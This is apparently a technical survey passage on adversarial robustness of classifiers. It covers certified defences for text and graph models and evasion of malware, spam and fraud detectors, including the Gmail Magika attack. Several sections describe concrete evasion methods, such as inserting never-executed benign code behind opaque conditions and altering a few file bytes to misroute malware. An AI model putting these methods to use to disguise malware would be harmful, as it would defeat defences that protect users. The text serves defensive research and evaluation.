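Under the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, an LSTM classifying IMDB reviews had an accuracy of 0% with ordinary training, 32.0% with an earlier form of adversarial training and 77.2% with the new method. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 89.8% to 88.2%. Averaging was not enough to make the classifier robust, since a simpler ensemble that swapped words for random synonyms in training and averaged over random swaps at test time reached only 8.1% under the same attack.

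Zhou and colleagues then removed one part of their method at a time. The table shows accuracy on IMDB reviews.

| Version | Unaltered | PWWS attack | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| One random version instead of an average | 85.8% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| Without moving synonyms' embeddings together | 86.2% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| Without the search for harmful mixtures | 87.8% | 73.6% | 40.8% |
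| Without synonyms of synonyms in training | 86.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% |

Of the four parts, averaging contributed the least under both attacks, adding 1.8 points under PWWS and 9.4 under the genetic attack. Adversarial training, which is the search for harmful mixtures, contributed 34.6 points under the genetic attack.

These figures may all be too high, because neither attack was designed for a classifier whose scores change from one query to the next. An adaptive attacker could query each candidate several times and average the scores. The defence also drew its synonyms from the same kind of list as the genetic attack, so the test doesn't measure how well the defence resists misspellings, added words or paraphrases. The title of the conference version, *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2021), limits the claim to synonyms.

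## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

A better attack could lower the robustness figures for any of the defences described so far. A certificate instead proves that no permitted change alters the label of a given input. Checking every permitted version of a text is impossible. The median film review has about 10³¹ of them under the rules used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Researchers therefore either calculate a range that contains the scores of all versions, or take a vote over randomly altered copies and calculate how far an attacker could shift it.

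### Interval bounds on a small network

Suppose a classifier represents each word by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the text is the single word "good", at (2, 1). The attacker may replace it with "decent", at (1, 1.5), or "fine", at (1.5, 0.5). The smallest box around all three words runs from 1 to 2 for x₁ and from 0.5 to 1.5 for x₂. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

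score = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂

and labels the text positive if the score is above 0. Interval bound propagation carries the box through these formulas:

1. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and at most 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 2.5.
2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.5.
3. The score is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 and at most 2 × 2.5 − 0 = 5.

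Even the lowest possible score is positive, so neither replacement can change the label. In a longer text each word has its own box, and one pass through the network covers every combination of replacements.

The three words actually score 3.5, 3 and 1.5, well above the lower bound of 0.25. The bound is loose because the box contains points that are not words, and because step 3 combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no point in the box has both. If the network subtracted 1 from every score, all three words would still be positive, but the lower bound would be −0.75 and the proof would fail. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

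### Training for a certificate

An ordinary network has such loose bounds that they prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep them tight, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest loss that the bounds allow

where κ sets the balance. Unlike PGD, which can underestimate the worst loss, interval bounds can only overestimate it. Jia and colleagues started with small boxes and enlarged them during training. They also let the network learn to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without this rearrangement, they could not get above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

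They compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four random variants of each text. The attack was a version of the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues. It could replace any number of words, choosing from up to eight close neighbours for each. The table shows accuracy under this attack and the share of texts that each network provably labels correctly under every permitted replacement. The IMDB network is a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of adjacent words. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its network adds up word vectors.

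| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, proved | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Augmented | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

True robust accuracy on the tested reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0% for the certified IMDB network, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the augmented one. Augmentation came much closer to certified training on SNLI, probably because its sentences are short and random variants cover more of the possible combinations.

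Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in normal training. Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because searching for an attack at every step would have been too slow, so their results don't show whether certified or adversarial training works better.

Treating all synonyms as the same word would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness, but because synonyms form chains, it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that merging every chain would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

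Interval bounds get looser with every layer. The certified accuracy of an LSTM on IMDB was only 63.0%, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds for BERT are too loose to use.

### Why a large majority is a guarantee

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including BERT, because it uses only the labels the classifier outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes the input also changes the copies, but many of the possible copies stay the same and get the same label as before. If the original majority is large enough, the most common label therefore stays the same even if every other copy gets a different label.

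Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied this to synonyms. Their method makes each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words, which can include the word itself. A word and its synonym have overlapping lists. If q is the smallest share of a word's list that also appears in the list of any of its synonyms, then

vote after the attack ≥ vote before − (1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

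for an attack on n words. Suppose the attacker can replace three words in a review, each with q = 0.95. The product is about 0.86, so the vote can fall by at most 14 points. If 80% of the copies are positive, at least 66% will still be positive after the attack, and the label can't change.

With 20 such words, the vote could fall by 64 points, and no majority would be large enough. But many words belong to chains of at most 100 synonyms, and all the words in such a chain have the same list. Swapping one word for another in its chain doesn't change the vote, so the method can certify long reviews.

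The true vote share is unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from 5,000 copies. With two classes, they require a majority about 2.3 percentage points larger than the certificate would otherwise need, to keep the risk of a false certificate at 1% or less. They also train the classifier on random copies, a form of data augmentation.

The method proved a CNN correct on 81.2% of IMDB reviews and BERT on 87.35%, even if an attacker replaced every word with a listed synonym. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, the CNN's figure was 24.9%, still higher than the 14.0% proved with interval bounds.

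The length of the word lists matters a lot. When Ye and colleagues shortened them from 100 words to 20, the CNN's ordinary accuracy barely changed (from 88.1% to 88.5%), but certified accuracy fell to 65.6%. With lists of 1,000 words, the random copies lost so much meaning that ordinary accuracy dropped to 67.5%.

### Masking words

RanMASK, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, hides random words instead of replacing them. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the idea to models that rank texts. It explains that a copy of the text with many hidden words is unlikely to contain all the words an attacker has changed, and that the few changed words that remain are usually not enough to fool the classifier.

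The guarantee relies on the copies that contain none of the changed words. Suppose an article has 40 words and each copy keeps four of them. If the attacker changes five words, 57% of the copies contain none of the five and keep their old labels. The original label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 43 points, so a majority above 93% is safe. This holds whatever the new words are, so the method needs no list of synonyms.

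According to *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK with 90% of the words masked correctly identified the topic of 91.1% of news articles, and more than half of the articles had a certificate for five changed words. With 40% masked, accuracy was 96.2% and the certificates covered one changed word. The second result is hard to reconcile with the argument above, because a changed word is still visible in 60% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Certificates at low masking rates may therefore not be valid.

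### Added and deleted edges

For graphs, each random copy adds or deletes edges. Using the same probability for both would ruin most graphs, because they have far more missing edges than existing ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) calculate in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that flipping 1% of all entries in Cora-ML's adjacency matrix would add about 28 random edges per node, when the average node has six. Their method deletes edges with high probability and adds them with very low probability, and it gives separate guarantees for attacks that add edges and attacks that delete them.

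In the simplest version, the copies only delete edges. Suppose each edge is deleted with a probability of 0.8, and the classifier labels an account "fraudulent" in 90% of the copies. If the fraudster adds two edges, both are missing from 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the new copies. Those copies are otherwise like copies of the original graph, so at least 0.64 × 90% = 57.6% of the votes are still "fraudulent". With a third added edge, the guaranteed share falls to 46%.

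The same majority is safe against up to seven deletions. Deleting an edge only removes copies that were already part of the vote, whereas adding one creates new copies, and the classifier might be wrong on all of them.

Bojchevski and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of GNN, using a million random copies for each certificate. They concluded that none of the networks was really robust, especially to edge changes. They also concluded that added edges were the hardest to certify because most nodes have few neighbours.

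Changes to node features were easier to certify. For a GCN on Cora-ML, certificates covered an average of 12.65 deleted features or 4.94 added ones, compared with 2.03 of each when additions and deletions had the same probability.

Certificates for deletions are useful even if real attackers mostly add edges. If a fraudster has already added three edges, the clean graph is three deletions away from the one the defender sees. A certificate for three deletions covers that clean graph, so it proves that the added edges didn't change the account's label.

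### "Certified" figures that are not proofs

The methods above differ in the changes they cover, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Method | Classifier and texts | Changes covered | Ordinary accuracy | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | CNN, IMDB | Any number of words, listed neighbours only | 81% | 74.2% |
| SAFER | CNN, IMDB | Any number of words, listed synonyms only | 88.1% | 81.2% |
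| SAFER | BERT, IMDB | Same | not reported | 87.35% |
| RanMASK | News topics | Any five words, any replacement | 91.1% | over 50% |

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. It lists the IMDB result as 7.2% better than the runner-up's, but SAFER had reported a higher IMDB result two years earlier. The two papers probably used different settings.

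Some newer papers use the word "certified" for results that are not proofs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how quickly a network's output can change. Their growth bound matrix M gives the highest rate at which each input number j can change each output i, so that

change in output i ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ × |δⱼ|

where δⱼ is the change to input j. If a two-class network's score is +2 and this sum is at most 1.5 for every permitted change, the label is safe. Training adds the entries of M to the loss to keep them small.

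Bouri and Saoud's method could give a certificate of robustness, but they don't report how many texts have one. Their "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is an LSTM's accuracy on 1,000 reviews under one attack, SememePSO. The same network's accuracy was 76.8% under another attack, PWWS. They also report that, on 500 IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, BERT kept 90.6% accuracy with their method and 84.4% with Text-CRS, a 2024 method based on randomised smoothing. Like the LSTM figures, these are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

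Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on how quickly those rates change. They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, although the network classifies only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. The first figure can be higher because they attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly. The 2025 paper describes its 1,000 texts only as a random sample. Multiplying the 2026 figures by ordinary accuracy makes the two papers' results roughly comparable. The table shows accuracy under SememePSO.

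| Texts and classifier | 2025 method | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

Counted this way, the reported gains of up to 23.4 points become losses. The same happens under the other two attacks Bouri and colleagues used.

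### Outside the guarantee

A proof that a classifier is robust to substitutions from a list of synonyms doesn't cover words outside that list. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified methods unrealistically assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. In their comparison, BERT with SAFER had 9.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, although Ye and colleagues had certified an accuracy of 87.35%. TextFooler's default settings allow many words that are not on SAFER's lists, which probably explains much of the gap.

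Paraphrases are also outside these guarantees. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) attacked RanMASK with MAYA, which rewrites phrases as well as single words, and RanMASK's accuracy on news topics fell to 19.8%. Jia and colleagues' certificates don't cover inserted or deleted words, so they don't protect against a spammer who adds four harmless words. Interval bounds could in principle cover misspellings, but each word has far more misspellings than synonyms, so the boxes would grow.

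Voting is also slow. Certifying ten million emails a day with 5,000 copies of each would take 50 billion runs of the filter. Interval bounds are much faster. Jia and colleagues used them to certify 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

The argument for accepting these limits is that a proof, however narrow, is permanent. Bojchevski and colleagues say defenders should never assume that future attackers will fail to break a defence that lacks a proof, whereas certificates are "by definition unbreakable". No new attack can push the certified CNN's accuracy on the tested reviews below 74.2% if it uses the same replacement words. Most of the defences that adaptive attacks broke had no such guarantee. A certificate can still be wrong if the proof or the code contains a mistake, but other researchers can check for that without inventing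 a better attack.

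## Do the defences help detectors of spam, malware and fraud in use?

Most of the results so far come from photographs, film reviews and citation graphs, where any change within the budget is allowed. A malware author needs a program that still runs, and a fraudster has to move money between actual accounts. These requirements rule out many of the attacks described earlier, but they still allow very large changes, because nobody compares a malicious file with an earlier version of it.

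### From a list of features to a working program

A malware detector turns a program into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code. A feature-space attack changes this list directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself. For images the two are nearly the same, because the features are pixels. For software, an attacker may know which features would fool the detector without knowing how to write a program that has them.

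Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that a problem-space attack has to specify:

- the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it
- the behaviour that has to survive, such as stealing passwords
- what would make the result look genuine to a person who inspects it
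- the clean-up it has to withstand, such as a tool that deletes unused code

Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the attacker didn't mean to touch. If δ is the intended change, the program ends up with the features

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. Suppose an app scores +3 on a linear detector that flags anything above 0, and the attacker wants to add two features worth −2 each. The score should fall to −1. But if the code that contains them also needs a permission worth +1.5, the app scores +0.5 and the detector still catches it. Side effects can also help the attacker, and it is generally impossible to calculate them in advance.

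Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, that copes with side effects by measuring them first:

1. Take the 500 features most typical of benign apps, and cut up to five pieces of code containing each one out of real benign apps.
2. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features come with it, and discard the pieces that raise the score overall.
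3. Sort the rest by how far each would lower the score of the malicious app. Skip any that add more than one new permission, or one that Android classes as dangerous.
4. Add pieces until the predicted score is low enough, and put each behind a condition that is always false when the app runs but that a code analyser can't easily resolve.

The added code never runs, so the malicious behaviour stays the same. The attacker knew everything about the detector.

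They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its evidence over more features. The spam filter in the opening example that took thirty harmless words to fool instead of four did the same. DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. The attack disguised every app each detector had caught, except those on which the code-editing tool crashed. It usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

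Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average, but this was hardly an obstacle because one piece of transplanted code adds many features. An earlier attack on Android malware changed at most 20 features, and under that limit Sec-SVM would probably have looked robust.

One possible defence is a detector whose score never falls when a program gains features, so attackers can't evade it by padding malware with extra ones. Pierazzi and colleagues note that when other researchers tried this on Windows malware, the detector produced many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average.

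### Adversarial training on program files

Some detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. Changing a single byte can break a program, so attackers began with bytes that don't affect how it runs. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious Windows files and tested them on MalConv, a neural network that reads whole files. Random bytes had little effect, but 60% of the files evaded detection when the researchers chose the bytes using the network's gradient.

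Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), trained MalConv against three attacks that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The first appends bytes, as above. The second replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. The last two attacks keep only the changes that move the file's score toward misclassification.

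Rewriting instructions took an average of 74 minutes per file, so one pass of adversarial training would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited each training attack to ten rounds instead of 200, sped up the code and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. One pass then took between one and ten days.

They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of benign files, then ran fresh attacks of up to 200 rounds on 100 malicious files. The last column shows how much unaltered malware the detector caught at that threshold.

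| Adversarial training on | Moved code succeeds | Rewritten code succeeds | Added bytes succeed | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Moved code (average of four settings) | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

The combined training protected against all three attacks, but the detector missed 8.8% of ordinary malware, up from 3.9%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many attackers disguise their files this way.

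Measuring detection at a fixed false-positive rate also exposed a failure that average accuracy could have hidden. When Lucas and colleagues trained on files with up to 5% of added bytes, the detector caught only 17% of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. To keep false positives that low, the threshold had to be so lenient that the attacks succeeded more often than before. Training with at most 1% of added bytes worked much better and also helped against attacks that added 5%.

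Data augmentation helped little, as it had for text. Random rewriting gave no protection, and training on randomly moved code reduced that attack's success only from 90% to 78%. Training on code moved to mislead the detector reduced it to 13%.

Lucas and colleagues trained a malware detector on files whose most influential bytes they had changed without checking whether the programs would still run. Training on these files lowered the success of all three attacks, even though the files no longer worked as programs. But the detector then caught only 86% of unaltered malware, the largest drop among the detectors they later compared.

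Adversarial training gave less protection against changes that were not part of the training. Lucas and colleagues made other changes to the same 100 files, such as renaming or adding sections. The ordinary detector caught 23% of the altered files, and the one trained on all three attacks caught 49%. Some of these changes occasionally break the program, so some of the files that evaded detection may no longer have worked.

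These results fit those of the earlier *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), which tested twelve attacks and four defences and found that adversarial training was the only defence from image research that worked well on malware.

### An ensemble of Android detectors

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tested whether an ensemble of malware detectors improves on adversarial training alone. They trained one neural network and an ensemble of five on the same mixture of attacks, then tried 26 attacks on both. The table shows two of these attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker makes each malicious app resemble 30 benign ones in turn and uses whichever version evades detection. The mixed attack runs several gradient attacks in each round and keeps the most damaging result.

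| Apps | Detector | Benign apps flagged | Caught under mimicry | Caught under mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (older) | Ordinary network | 0.32% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Drebin (older) | One trained network | 3.66% | 80.4% | 63.1% |
| Drebin (older) | Trained ensemble | 4.96% | 83.0% | 36.1% |
| Androzoo (2017) | Ordinary network | 0.48% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Androzoo (2017) | One trained network | 2.13% | 22.9% | 19.1% |
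| Androzoo (2017) | Trained ensemble | 4.32% | 48.9% | 36.5% |

Adversarial training made a large difference on both collections. The ensemble did better than the single trained network on the newer apps, but much worse under the mixed attack on the older ones.

The comparison favours the trained detectors because Li and Li did not hold the false-positive rate fixed. On the newer apps, the ensemble flagged nine times as many benign apps as the ordinary network. An app store that checks 10,000 benign apps a day would wrongly block about 430 of them with the ensemble, compared with 48 with the ordinary network.

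The attacks may also be weaker than they look. Li and Li tested whether ten randomly chosen altered apps still worked. The original versions of two of them would not run in the test environment. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. An attacker cannot use a broken app, so many of the successes may not be real evasions.

### Thirteen bytes and Gmail

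Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages. A quick check looks for known malware, then a component called a router identifies the file type and passes the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of the routers was Magika, a neural network that Google had also released publicly. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika instead of the scanners in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

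Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Nasr and colleagues chose which bytes to change with a version of GCG, the gradient attack that adds gibberish to text. When the files didn't have to keep working, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of them. When they did, changing 13 bytes achieved the same success rate on seven common file types. This requirement made the attack only slightly harder because most formats have room for comments or other data that programs ignore.

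They then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, and it arrived. This was a single demonstration under favourable conditions, since popular antivirus scanners already failed to detect that PDF. The researchers had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name because Gmail also uses the ending to choose a scanner. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, but other systems might not open it.

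The public version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so this was a white-box attack. Keeping the parameters secret gave limited protection. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random start, examples made on one copy fooled another only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. But an attacker who trained many copies and made examples that fooled all of them did almost as well as with the original model. Hiding which parts of the file the network reads also failed, because the attacker could send test files to narrow down the possibilities and then train copies to match.

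Adversarial training also gave limited protection. Training with a budget of ten bytes lowered Magika's ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97%, and a budget of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that exceeded the training budget soon succeeded almost every time. The training examples targeted the public model rather than the one being trained, so this was closer to data augmentation than to standard adversarial training. The results don't show how well Magika would have done if it had been trained on fresh attacks against itself.

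The defence that Google adopted uses one round of AES encryption with a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before the network reads them. The network learns to classify scrambled files, and copies trained with other keys reveal little about how to fool it. An attacker who trained 512 copies had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Kerckhoffs' principle allows this kind of secret because the operator can replace the key by retraining the network. The defence offers no protection if the key leaks, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can query Gmail's model often enough may still evade detection.

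They also doubt that one can learn much about malware by counting bytes, since malware authors already encrypt and rearrange their files so that no two copies look alike. The count is still useful for comparing defences.

### Spam and machine-written text

Spammers can evade detection more easily than malware authors, since a message with a few odd words still works. Small tests can make it look harder than it is. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT to detect spam in a public collection of text messages. On the test set, it caught 66 of 71 spam messages and flagged two of 487 legitimate ones. They then made a few fixed changes to a handful of spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network" and adding "Thanks for your time." The filter still caught every message it had caught before the changes.

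This is weak evidence of how robust the filter is. Nobody searched for changes that would mislead this filter in particular, and an attack that works on 45% of messages would still fail on five in a row about 5% of the time. Hummel and colleagues describe the test as educational and draw no broader conclusion. The filter had missed one message but caught it once it contained misspellings, then missed it again when the researchers added a step that cleaned up the text.

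The stronger attacks described earlier did fool spam filters, and retraining helped mainly against attacks like those used in training.

Attackers have even more freedom against detectors of machine-written text. A spammer has to keep the offer and the link, but a student hiding that a chatbot wrote an essay only has to keep the general sense, and can ask another model to rephrase every sentence. The rephrased essay is still machine-written, so its true label hasn't changed. The detector also needs a very low false-positive rate, because each false positive means somebody is wrongly accused of cheating. Retraining on one model's paraphrases would probably help against that model, but the tests on other text models give little reason to expect protection against a different kind of rewriting.

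### Accounts, connections and calls

In the graph experiments, the attacker could usually add or delete any edge. A fraudster can open accounts and send payments, but can't delete a payment that a victim has already made. On a social network, a bot can request a connection, but the other person has to accept it. Suppose a bot needs five links to honest accounts to outweigh its other neighbours in the classifier's decision, and one person in ten accepts its requests. It then has to send about 50 requests to strangers, which alone may make it look suspicious.

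Most attackers can still add harmless connections, and this can be enough to evade detection. In the network intrusion test described earlier, connections to random targets hid one botnet almost completely from a detector that had not been adversarially trained.

Malware detectors that use call graphs, which record which functions in a program call which others, have a similar weakness. Code transplanted from a benign app adds its functions and calls to the graph even if they never run. The attacker can add nodes and edges freely, but removing a call may break the malware. A defence that assumes attackers make equal numbers of additions and deletions would be tested against unrealistic attacks.

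### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers don't use gradients to evade detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they brought together researchers from universities and industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build an attack outside research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports the same for network intrusion, and considers simple changes made without knowledge of the detector to be the most practical attacks. Gradients are hard to use because outsiders can't see a company's model or easily query it, and because the features depend on each other, so that sending more packets, for instance, also changes the number of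 bytes.

Published lists of real incidents contradict this less than they seem to. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases collected by MITRE, an American research organisation, and other well-known examples. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malicious intent, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, a successful attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

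Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases, and give the usual explanation that attackers usually have easier ways to reach their goal than computing gradients. If that is right, a company with a limited budget should test its detector against misspellings, junk code and newly written messages before it pays for adversarial training.

But this evidence is limited, because a defender who finds a missed email or file can seldom tell how the attacker arrived at it, so gradient attacks could go unnoticed. Attackers also don't need the company's own gradients. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection using a copy they had trained themselves, and Magika's gradients were public. Simple changes sometimes fail where a gradient works. In Kolosnjaji and colleagues' test, random bytes hardly ever got a file past MalConv.

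The other part of the argument is that attacks are getting cheaper to produce. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that once someone has written an attack as an optimisation problem, a program can produce adversarial examples in large numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues say that a service for disguising other people's malware is a realistic threat, because its customers would not need to understand the method. The benchmark of image defences showed that AI agents can now write some attacks cheaply too.

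Adversarial training may be worthwhile even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right, because training on gradient attacks can also protect against crude ones. Li and Li disguised newer Android apps without using the detector, by running a standard tool that renames variables, encrypts text and adds junk code. The ordinary network caught 13.8% of the apps, the adversarially trained network 48.3% and the ensemble 100%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because these percentages fit a sample of only 29 apps and the ensemble also flagged far more benign apps.

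### What surrounds the model

Companies rarely rely on one model, and the other parts of the system can make up for some of its weaknesses. Frequent retraining also makes an attacker's preparations outdated. Pierazzi and colleagues' stock of benign code, for example, works only while the detector's weights stay roughly the same. But retraining on malware caught last week prepares the detector for disguises that attackers have already used, and adversarial training takes days even on a large system. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shortens part of this work with quick measurements that identify the most robust detector in a group using 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

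Query limits stop attackers from testing thousands of versions of a message, but the best text attacks need only about 30 queries per message once the attacker has prepared on a similar model. A secret key makes copies of the detector less useful to attackers, but does not stop them from querying the real system. Using both defences blocks more attacks than using either alone.

Detectors are harder to fool all at once when they rely on different features. The code that Pierazzi and colleagues add never runs, so a detector that monitors the app while it is running would record the same behaviour as before. Li and Li sent 800 disguised apps to VirusTotal, which runs each file through more than 70 antivirus scanners. Before the attack, about 99% of the apps set off at least 24 scanners. Afterwards, most set off fewer than 25, but every app still set off at least one. Kaspersky's scanner was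 barely affected, while McAfee's and Symantec's missed many more. Blocking every file that any scanner flags would have stopped all 800 apps, but it would also block every harmless file that any scanner flags by mistake.

An extra component helps only if the attacker has to evade it as well as the others. Google added Magika to Gmail because it recognised many file types more accurately than the older tools. But Magika also decided which scanner would examine each file, so an attacker who fooled it could keep a malicious file from reaching the right scanner.
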